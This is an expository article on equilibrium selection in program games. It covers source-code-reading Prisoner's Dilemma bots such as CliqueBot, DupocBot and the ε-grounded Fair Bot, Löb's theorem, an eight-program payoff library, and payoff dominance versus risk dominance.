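# Selecting among cooperative programs: payoff dominance, risk dominance and the Harsanyi–Selten theory in program games

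## Program games and why they have many equilibria

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's source code as input and outputs an action. Game theorists use the model for software agents that can inspect each other and for institutions with public rules, such as two companies that can read each other's bylaws. Players who would defect in an ordinary one-shot game can cooperate in a program game, and many different programs let them do so. But two programs that each cooperate with their own copy may defect against each other.

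Players who write their programs separately therefore face a problem of equilibrium selection, the branch of game theory that studies which of several stable outcomes rational players should expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave the classical answers in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, relying mainly on payoff dominance, risk dominance and a method called the tracing procedure.

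### The underlying game

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open. Opening the space is cooperating (C) and keeping it closed is defecting (D). The payoffs below are from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), with player 1's payoff first.

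| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Player 1: D | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of -1) and lowers the other player's by 3.

A best reply is a choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Here defecting is the best reply to both actions. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is strict if a player who changes alone always ends up worse off. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is strict because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 0 to -1. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each.

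### From actions to programs

In the program game the players choose programs instead of actions. Suppose player 1 submits program p and player 2 submits program q. The computer runs p with the text of q as input, and q with the text of p as input. Write p(q) and q(p) for the two resulting actions. Player 1's payoff is then

U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(q), q(p)),

where u₁ comes from the table above, and player 2's payoff follows in the same way. Every program has to produce an action in the end. Tennenholtz ensures this with a programming language that has no loops; another convention is to count a program that never stops as defecting.

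A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Preston McAfee's 1984 work and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with first showing that access to source code makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Ariel Rubinstein presented the result again in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, along with a general theorem about which payoffs such games can sustain. Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

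All four authors relied on a program of the same kind, now usually called CliqueBot:

```
1  if the other program's text is identical to mine:
2      cooperate
3  else:
4      defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the test on line 1 succeeds for each of them, line 2 runs, and each earns 2. If player 1 submits any other program instead, the test in player 2's CliqueBot fails, so it goes to line 4 and defects. Player 1 then earns -1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. Both are worse than 2, so two CliqueBots form a strict equilibrium.

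Line 1 requires a program to know its own text. A programmer can arrange this even if the computer supplies only the opponent's code, because some programs, known as quines, reproduce their own source.

A pair of DefectBots, which defect whatever they read, is also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 0 against DefectBot. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium in the original game, where a player who deviates alone earns less, but this program equilibrium is not strict. A player who replaces DefectBot with CliqueBot still defects against the other DefectBot and still earns 0.

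CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If one player adds a space to the file, the two programs defect on each other even though they follow the same rule. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a hypothetical programmer from a different community who writes the same idea slightly differently, which results in mutual defection. Two families of programs avoid this problem by responding to what the other program does.

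### Cooperation by proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It checks candidate proofs of up to k characters in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give the code in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. An earlier version without the length limit is called FairBot.

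If the formal system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because there is no proof that such a program cooperates.

When the program plays against its own copy, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is much harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other cooperates, which looks like a regress that no finite proof could contain. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

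The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For any statement S, if a formal system contains a proof of "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also contains a proof of S. Let S be "both DupocBots cooperate". The conditional is easy to prove from the code alone, because if a short enough proof of S exists, each program's search will find it and each program will then cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate.

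Critch and colleagues outline the argument behind the theorem in four steps, which are as follows for DupocBot.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof of the fact that Ψ has one. Combining this fact with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
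3. A proof that both programs cooperate is exactly what each DupocBot searches for, and finding it makes each of them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is Ψ itself, and the reasoning so far has therefore proved it.
4. Ψ now has a proof, so by step 3 both programs cooperate.

The argument relies only on the fact that a program would find a proof, if there is one, and act on it. It never traces one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning layer by layer.

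With a length limit of ten characters, a program could not prove even that CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever it reads, will cooperate. The bounded form of Löb's theorem guarantees only that two copies of a program cooperate above some threshold. The size of this threshold is an open problem, which Levine (2026) presents to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*. Duclaux and colleagues have verified the cooperation result by computer in the proof language Lean. Searching all strings in alphabetical order takes exponentially long, but the argument does not depend on the search order, and a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately.

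The theorem does not always lead to cooperation, either. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two copies of CupodBot defect on each other, even though its rule sounds more generous, because the self-fulfilling proof in this case is a proof of defection.

Two DupocBots are in equilibrium. Each earns 2, and a player could earn more only by defecting against a program that cooperates, but DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The equilibrium is not strict. A player who switches to CooperateBot also earns 2, because DupocBot can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Unlike CliqueBot, which defects against any program other than a copy of itself, DupocBot still cooperates if it can prove, within its length limit, that the new program cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects, even against some programs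 that do cooperate. For example, Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, so a player who switches to CupodBot drops from 2 to -1.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also determine its opponent's action by running the opponent. The naive version, "run the other program against me and copy its action", never halts against a copy of itself, because each simulation starts another.

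*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by adding randomness. Its program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of the programs cooperates outright. Each level above then copies the move from the level below, so both players cooperate. With ε at one tenth, a chain involves ten runs on average.

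Because the program randomizes, it sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against it, DefectBot earns 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3ε, while a copy of the program earns 2. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3, and the same bound covers opponents that defect only some of the time. At ε = 0.1, DefectBot's expected payoff is 0.3.

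Another way to stop the recursion is to simulate the opponent against a fixed third program. TitForTatBot runs the other program against CooperateBot and copies its move. When TitForTatBot plays its own copy, the simulation ends after two steps because CooperateBot runs no simulations. But this only tests how the opponent plays against CooperateBot, so an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against TitForTatBot earns 3.

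Simulation has a practical advantage over proof because running a large neural network is routine, while proving anything about its output may be impossible. Simulation is harder to manage with more than two players, because a program that simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, starts a growing tree of simulations that may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, from which each calculates how many layers of simulation remain. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome that text-comparing programs can.

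### How many equilibria there are

The range of equilibrium outcomes is very wide. Results that describe it are known as folk theorems, after similar results for repeated games that circulated among game theorists before anyone published them. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some choice of actions, including random ones. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their threat point, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to. In two-player games, this equals the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves. The folk theorem for program games, which Tennenholtz proved for any finite number of players, is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational.

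In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 0, because a player facing a defector can always defect. Let player 1 cooperate with probability a and player 2 with probability b. The table then gives

player 1's payoff = 3b − a, and player 2's payoff = 3a − b.

Any a and b that give both players a payoff of at least 0 describe an equilibrium outcome. These make up two thirds of all possible combinations, including full cooperation (a = b = 1) and full defection (a = b = 0). Another example is a = 1 and b = ½, where player 1 always cooperates, player 2 cooperates half the time, and the payoffs are ½ and 2½.

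The proof extends the CliqueBot idea. Both players submit the same program, which plays its part of the agreed outcome if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise holds the other player down to the threat point. In the lopsided example, if the texts match, the program cooperates when running for player 1 and cooperates with probability ½ when running for player 2. If the texts differ, it defects. A player who submits anything else earns at most 0, so even player 1, with a payoff of only ½, has no reason to change. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than 0, since that player could switch to DefectBot.

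The theorem is of limited help to a player who has to submit a program, because it shows which payoffs some pair of matching programs can support but assumes that the players submit matching programs. Suppose that player 2 submits the lopsided program just described and player 1 submits the version with the roles reversed. Each program is part of an equilibrium, but their texts differ, so both programs defect and both players earn 0.

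Agreeing in advance to aim for 2 each would not be enough either. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other DupocBot, CliqueBot defects because the other program's text differs from its own, DupocBot defects because it finds no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate, and again both players earn 0. There are also endless versions of CliqueBot, one for every way of spacing or commenting the file. Two copies of the same version form a strict equilibrium in which each earns 2, but any two different versions defect on each other. Players who chose independently and at random among ten such versions would match one time in ten and earn 0.2 each on average.

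Two different programs are compatible if they cooperate with each other. Oesterheld showed in a 2022 note that the ε-grounded Fair Bot is compatible with DupocBot and with two other proof-based programs, under a mild condition on the settings of one of them. The proof-based programs are also compatible with each other, so any pairing of the four is an equilibrium in which both players earn 2. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Compatibility is encouraging for a player who wants to avoid exact coordination, but it is not part of the definition of equilibrium. By that definition, a pair of CliqueBots is at least as good as a pair of DupocBots, and better if strictness counts. Preferring one pair to the other requires a further criterion.

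### Efficient and safe equilibria

The standard example for such criteria is the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately whether to go after a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this game has two strict equilibria. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. The stag equilibrium is efficient, while the hare equilibrium is safe. A hunter should hunt stag only if they think the other will do so with a probability above three quarters.

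Both hunters earn more in the stag equilibrium, so payoff dominance selects it. Risk dominance selects the hare equilibrium, because a hunter who considers the other's two choices equally likely expects 3 from the hare and only 2 from the stag.

A program game need not contain this conflict between efficiency and safety. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing when he could have had a hare, whereas a player who submits CliqueBot and meets DefectBot earns 0, the same as if they had submitted DefectBot. CooperateBot is risky, since it earns -1 against DefectBot. Whether efficiency and safety conflict therefore depends on which programs are available and what each earns against the others.

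## Reducing the game to a finite table of programs

Harsanyi and Selten defined their theory for finite games, but a program game has infinitely many programs. Before applying any of their criteria, an analyst has to choose a library, a finite list of programs available to both players. The analyst then works out what each program does against every other and enters the payoffs in a table.

### Obstacles

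Some pairs of programs never produce an action. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs of such pairs undefined, which would leave gaps in the table. Duclaux and colleagues avoid the gaps by requiring every program in a library to halt against every program in it, including a copy of itself. This rules out MirrorBot, for example. MirrorBot runs its opponent against MirrorBot and copies the resulting action, so it never halts against its own copy.

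Even if both programs halt, running them may be impractical, because a search for proofs of up to k characters can take exponentially long. A small limit makes the search feasible but can change the outcome. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot plays against DefectBot. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot cannot prove that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates and earns -1. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof, defects and earns 0. Each table entry therefore has to be a theorem about what the programs would do, including the limits for which it holds.

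An algorithm can find the outcomes when there is no limit on the length of the proofs that programs can use. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that act on whether certain statements about their opponent have proofs. It translated each program's rule into a formula of provability logic and showed that any two such formulas determine a unique outcome. But no real computer could run these programs, and the algorithm doesn't show how long the proofs are.

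The last obstacle is that the same program can be written in infinitely many ways, so the analyst needs a rule for when two programs count as one.

### An eight-program library

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published the following library for the Prisoner's Dilemma, along with the outcome of every pairing.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate. |
| DefectBot | Always defect. |
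| TitForTatBot | Run the opponent against CooperateBot and copy its action. |
| DBot | Run the opponent against DefectBot and do the opposite. |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot. |
| DupocBot | Cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. |
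| CupodBot | Defect only after finding a proof that the opponent defects. |

In the table of outcomes, the row program's action comes first. DupocBot and CupodBot have the same length limit k, and the entries hold for every sufficiently large k. The entries marked † depend on an open question about the length of proofs.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
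| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| DBot | D, C | C, D | C, D | D, D | C, D | C, D | C, D† | C, C |
| OBot | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, C | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| EBot | D, C | D, D | C, D | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, D† | C, C |
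| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C† | D, D | D, C† | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, D | D, D |

When TitForTatBot plays OBot, it runs OBot against CooperateBot. OBot cooperates in that run because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so TitForTatBot cooperates too. OBot runs TitForTatBot against CooperateBot and then against DefectBot. TitForTatBot cooperates in the first run but defects in the second, which fails OBot's second test, so OBot defects. The entry in TitForTatBot's row and OBot's column is therefore C, D.

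In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, a player earns 2 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and -1 for cooperating alone. The row player's payoffs are therefore as follows.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
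| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | -1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | -1 | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1† | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | -1 | 3 | -1 | 2 | -1† | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3† | 0 | 3† | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | -1 | 0 |

Each entry needs only one number, the row program's payoff, because the game is symmetric. When TitForTatBot meets OBot, TitForTatBot's payoff of -1 is in its row under OBot, and OBot's payoff of 3 is in its row under TitForTatBot. The best reply to a program is the row with the highest number in that program's column.

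### Proving the outcomes

The library has 36 pairings, including each program against a copy of itself. In 21 of them, neither program searches for proofs, so the outcome can be worked out by following the simulations by hand. The other 15 involve DupocBot or CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues used four methods to settle all but two of them.

- **Soundness.** Because the formal system proves only true statements, DupocBot defects against DefectBot whatever the limit.
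- **Completeness.** Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any statement that holds in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. "CooperateBot cooperates" is such a statement, so DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates if k is large enough. The theorem does not say how large.
- **Löb's theorem.** This covers DupocBot and CupodBot against their own copies.
- **Transposition.** Exchanging C and D throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. If the same exchange turns every proof into another valid proof of equal length, the two programs' searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

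Critch and colleagues considered the symmetry argument in 2022 but noted a gap in it, because the proof checker need not treat the two letters alike. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a formal system that treats them alike. It adds to Peano arithmetic two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which.

The whole theory was then formalized in Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it.

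### Two entries that depend on an open question

The unsettled pairings are DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot. DBot begins by running DupocBot against DefectBot. DupocBot defects there, so DBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that DBot cooperates. Such a proof would have to show that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails, meaning that no proof of at most k characters concludes that DefectBot cooperates.

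Proving that DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail is harder than it looks. A formal system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that the search fails leads in a few more lines to a proof that the system has no contradiction of up to about k characters. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it is free of contradictions of every length. It can prove this for any particular length by a finite check, but the proof may be too long for DupocBot to find.

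The known bounds do not settle whether the proof fits within k characters. The proof needs at least k^ε characters for some positive ε, a result that *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) credits to Harvey Friedman, but this can be far less than k. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pavel Pudlák showed that for a wide class of theories the length of the shortest proof is at most polynomial in k, but a program that stops at k characters would not find a proof of k² characters. For some theories with finitely many axioms, the upper bound is a fixed multiple of k, but even a proof of 2k characters would be too long.

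Duclaux and colleagues also show that when a bounded proof search fails, sometimes no proof of that failure fits within the search's own length limit. Their example is a program that searches for a proof of up to k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So it finds none and defects. A proof of up to k characters that the search fails and the program therefore defects would be one that the search was looking for, so no such proof exists.

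They call an unsettled condition of this kind a hinge, and by convention they assume that DupocBot does not find the proof. DupocBot therefore defects against DBot and EBot and earns 3 against each, while its opponent earns -1. If DupocBot did find the proof, it and its opponent would both cooperate and earn 2 each.

The same question arises for PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3 against it, while DupocBot earns 2.

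In the version without a length limit, PrudentBot runs the second test in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot could not prove that a proof search fails, so two PrudentBots could not cooperate. In the bounded version, both tests use the same system and the same limit, so whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot depends on the hinge. Under the convention, it defects against both.

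### The equilibria of the table

If neither player randomizes, the table has just two equilibria, neither of them strict. In one, both players choose DupocBot, and in the other, both choose DefectBot. In every other pairing, at least one player could earn more by switching programs.

Players can also choose a program at random, with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues enumerated all the equilibria of this kind by computer, using exact fractions. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build all the others by averaging. These fall into three groups, and within a group each player can use any of the strategies listed, so the four strategies in the first group make 16 extreme equilibria.

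| Group | Strategies | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 TitForTatBot, 1/3 DupocBot; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot, 1/9 DupocBot | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| Full defection | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

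DupocBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and it is the only program that appears in all of them. The payoff table shows why. Suppose that a player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. The other player earns 2 by cooperating. Switching to DefectBot would give 3c, and switching to OBot would give 2c + 3t. In equilibrium neither can exceed 2, so

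3c ≤ 2 and 2c + 3t ≤ 2.

The largest value of c + t that satisfies both conditions is 8/9, at c = 2/3 and t = 2/9. This leaves 1/9 for DupocBot. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can be part of a cooperative equilibrium only if DupocBot is likely enough to make exploiting them unprofitable.

The figure of 11/18 also comes from the table. Both players cooperate in only three cases: both choose CooperateBot (probability 1/4), one chooses CooperateBot and the other OBot (1/3), or both choose EBot (1/36). These probabilities add up to 22/36, or 11/18.

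If DupocBot did find these proofs, there would be five groups of equilibria instead of three. The two additional groups would each contain a single equilibrium. Both players cooperate with probability 14/27 in one and 43/147 in the other. Full cooperation would still be possible, with DupocBot still played with probability at least 1/9, but some of the mixtures in the table would no longer be equilibria. For example, against an opponent who plays CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3, a player could switch to DBot and earn 8/3.

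### Which programs can be merged

An analyst can treat two programs as one, without changing the game, if they meet two conditions:

1. They take the same action as each other against every program in the library.
2. Every program in the library takes the same action against both of them.

"Every program" includes the two programs themselves, so their rows in the payoff table are identical, and so are their columns. Merging such duplicates matters for any method that starts by giving each program an equal probability. Otherwise, if the library contained ten rewordings of DupocBot, the method would count it ten times.

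CliqueBots do not meet the conditions. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a copy of CliqueBot that differs only by a comment in the code. Both versions defect against all eight programs in the library, and each of the eight responds to both in the same way. But their payoffs against each other are as follows.

| | CliqueBot | CliqueBot with a comment |
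|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 |
| CliqueBot with a comment | 0 | 2 |

Merging them would replace these four entries with a single 2, which would remove the coordination problem from the analysis even though the players would still face it.

The second condition is necessary even if two programs act alike against everyone. For example, a program that cooperates only with the exact text of the original CliqueBot takes the same action as CliqueBot against every opponent, yet CliqueBot defects against it because its text is different. Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if they provably act alike against every opponent. They showed that the proof-based programs they studied, which include PrudentBot and the unbounded DupocBot, treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. In a library of only such programs, behavioural equivalence is enough to justify merging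 two programs.

Rewordings of DupocBot are usually duplicates. Critch proved that two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, provided their limits on proof length are large enough and grow enough with the length of the opponent's code. The programs need not share any code or even a programming language. Barasz and colleagues found that, without length limits, two such programs can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

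Whether two programs are duplicates also depends on the rest of the library. CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Under the hinge convention, it would be a duplicate of DupocBot if added to the eight-program library. But Duclaux and colleagues define another program, DupocTrollBot, which defects only if its opponent's code is exactly DupocBot's. If the library includes DupocTrollBot, DupocBot earns 0 against it and CIMCIC earns 3, so they are no longer duplicates. DupocTrollBot would not defect against a reworded DupocBot either, because the code would not match exactly.

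### Compatible programs

Programs that cannot be merged may still cooperate with each other. Oesterheld showed that four programs are compatible: DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

The argument for DupocBot and the ε-grounded Fair Bot is short.

1. If there is a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the Fair Bot, which either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
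3. So if there is a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Here CIMCIC has to prove only that the Fair Bot will cooperate if CIMCIC does. This follows directly from the Fair Bot's code, so CIMCIC does not need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the Fair Bot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The Fair Bot does so with probability 1 − ε, so it meets the requirement if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot would defect and the Fair Bot would cooperate one time in ten, giving average payoffs of 0.3 for PrudentBot and −0.1 for the Fair Bot.

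Any pairing of these four programs gives each player 2, so players choosing among them don't need to coordinate. A player may still have reasons to prefer one of the four, because they perform differently against other programs. PrudentBot earns more than the others against CooperateBot, and the Fair Bot loses a little to DefectBot.

This result has two limitations. Oesterheld's proofs ignore the length limit, and with a shared limit PrudentBot's cooperation depends on the hinge. The result is also specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all four programs aim for the same outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, similar programs would still face a coordination or bargaining problem.

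### Signs of a badly chosen library

A conclusion is fragile if adding or removing one program would overturn it. For example, DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium only because the library includes OBot, the only program in it that earns more than 2 against TitForTatBot. Without OBot, two TitForTatBots would form an equilibrium in which each player earns 2.

Adding a program can have the same effect. Duclaux and colleagues also analysed a library of twelve programs that includes CIMCIC. According to their outcome table, two copies of CIMCIC form a fully cooperative equilibrium without DupocBot. The probabilities of mutual cooperation were more stable, at 1, 11/18 and 0 in all four libraries that Duclaux and colleagues tested (with seven, eight, ten and twelve programs).

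Another warning sign is that the table omits a program that would exploit the apparent favourite. JustBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, the version of DupocBot without a length limit. Against the proof-based programs in their study, JustBot is as safe as FairBot. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against every other program earns 3 against JustBot. A table without programs that compare text would not show this weakness.

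The remedy is to look for exploiters outside the library as well as in it. DupocBot passes this test because no program can earn more than 2 against it.

The test does not measure how well DupocBot does against third parties, and some program can always make it do badly. DupocTrollBot, for example, cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 3, but defects against DupocBot, which earns 0. Barasz and colleagues proved that if any two of their proof-based programs behave differently, a third program of the same kind cooperates with one and defects against the other. So no program can do best in every library, and the analyst has to judge which programs players might realistically submit. Barasz and colleagues think programs that arbitrarily punish particular programs are unlikely to arise naturally. When Duclaux and colleagues added DupocTrollBot and a similar program aimed at CupodBot, the fully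 cooperative equilibria still used only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. However, a few of their simulated populations then remained near full defection.

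## Applying payoff dominance

Payoff dominance compares equilibria by what the players earn in them. Write Uᵢ(e) for player i's payoff in equilibrium e. Then e payoff-dominates another equilibrium f if

U₁(e) > U₁(f) and U₂(e) > U₂(f).

Both players have to earn strictly more.

The eight-program table has three groups of equilibria, in which each player earns 2, 3/2 and 0 respectively. Every fully cooperative equilibrium therefore payoff-dominates every equilibrium in the other two groups, including the pair of DefectBots. A larger library could not give both players more than 2, because their payoffs in this Prisoner's Dilemma never add up to more than 4.

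Payoff dominance selects mutual cooperation but not a particular program, because different choices of program can give the same payoffs. For example, two DupocBots earn 2 each, and so do two players who each choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3.

### When the tie matters

The tie does little harm in the eight-program library because any fully cooperative strategy is in equilibrium with any other. Two players who both choose from that group earn 2 each without coordinating further.

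This changes if the library also contains CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots earn the same payoffs as two DupocBots, but a CliqueBot and a DupocBot defect against each other. Players can therefore each choose a program from a payoff-dominant equilibrium and still earn 0.

Rewordings of CliqueBot also tie, but payoff dominance can distinguish between versions that carry out different plans. Suppose a second version, CliqueBot-½, cooperates with probability ½ if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 × ½ − ½ = 1 each.

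| | CliqueBot | CliqueBot-½ |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| CliqueBot-½ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an example of the Hi-Lo game. Gold and Colman (2018) use that game in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* to show that payoff dominance does not follow from the usual assumptions about rationality. Each player has a reason to submit CliqueBot only if the other is likely to submit it. Aumann and Sorin (1989) thought it obvious that rational players should aim for 2 each in this game, but noted that the pair earning 1 each is still an equilibrium. A theory that always selects the better pair has to add payoff dominance as a separate principle.

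Payoff dominance cannot rank two equilibria when each player prefers a different one. In the lopsided equilibrium from the first section, player 1 always cooperates, player 2 cooperates half the time, and they earn ½ and 2½. Player 2 prefers this to mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, but player 1 does not, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. More generally, no equilibrium payoff-dominates one in which at least one player cooperates with certainty. If that player is player 1, the possible payoffs range from 2 each to 0 for player 1 and 8/3 for player 2.

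Harsanyi and Selten had another way to exclude lopsided outcomes. Their postulates imply that a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution, as van Damme explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002). Among outcomes in which both players cooperate with the same probability, payoff dominance selects full cooperation.

### The priority of payoff dominance in the 1988 theory

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure lists candidate equilibria and eliminates any that another candidate dominates. Payoff dominance takes precedence over risk dominance when the two conflict, as they do in the stag hunt.

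Their main reason was that rational players can rely on each other to act in their common interest. As Gold and Colman summarize the argument, risk dominance matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is best for everyone, it is obvious what each player should do, and the uncertainty disappears. An agreement to play that equilibrium would also seem to need no enforcement, since no player gains by being the only one to break it.

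The argument is weaker when even a small doubt about the other player can make cooperating a bad choice. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, compare two stag hunts in which each player gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0 if both hunt hare. A player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets -1. A player who hunts stag alone gets -1 in the first game and -100 in the second. Payoff dominance selects stag in both games, but hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the other player hunts hare is at most 2/3 in the first game and 1/51, or about 2%, in the second.

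Payoff dominance also depends on payoffs that have no bearing on a player's own decision. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt from the first section gets an extra 2 whenever the other one hunts hare. His best replies stay the same, because he gets this bonus whatever he does. But two hare hunters now earn 5 each instead of 3, while two stag hunters still earn 4, so payoff dominance switches from stag to hare. Risk dominance does not change, because it depends only on best replies.

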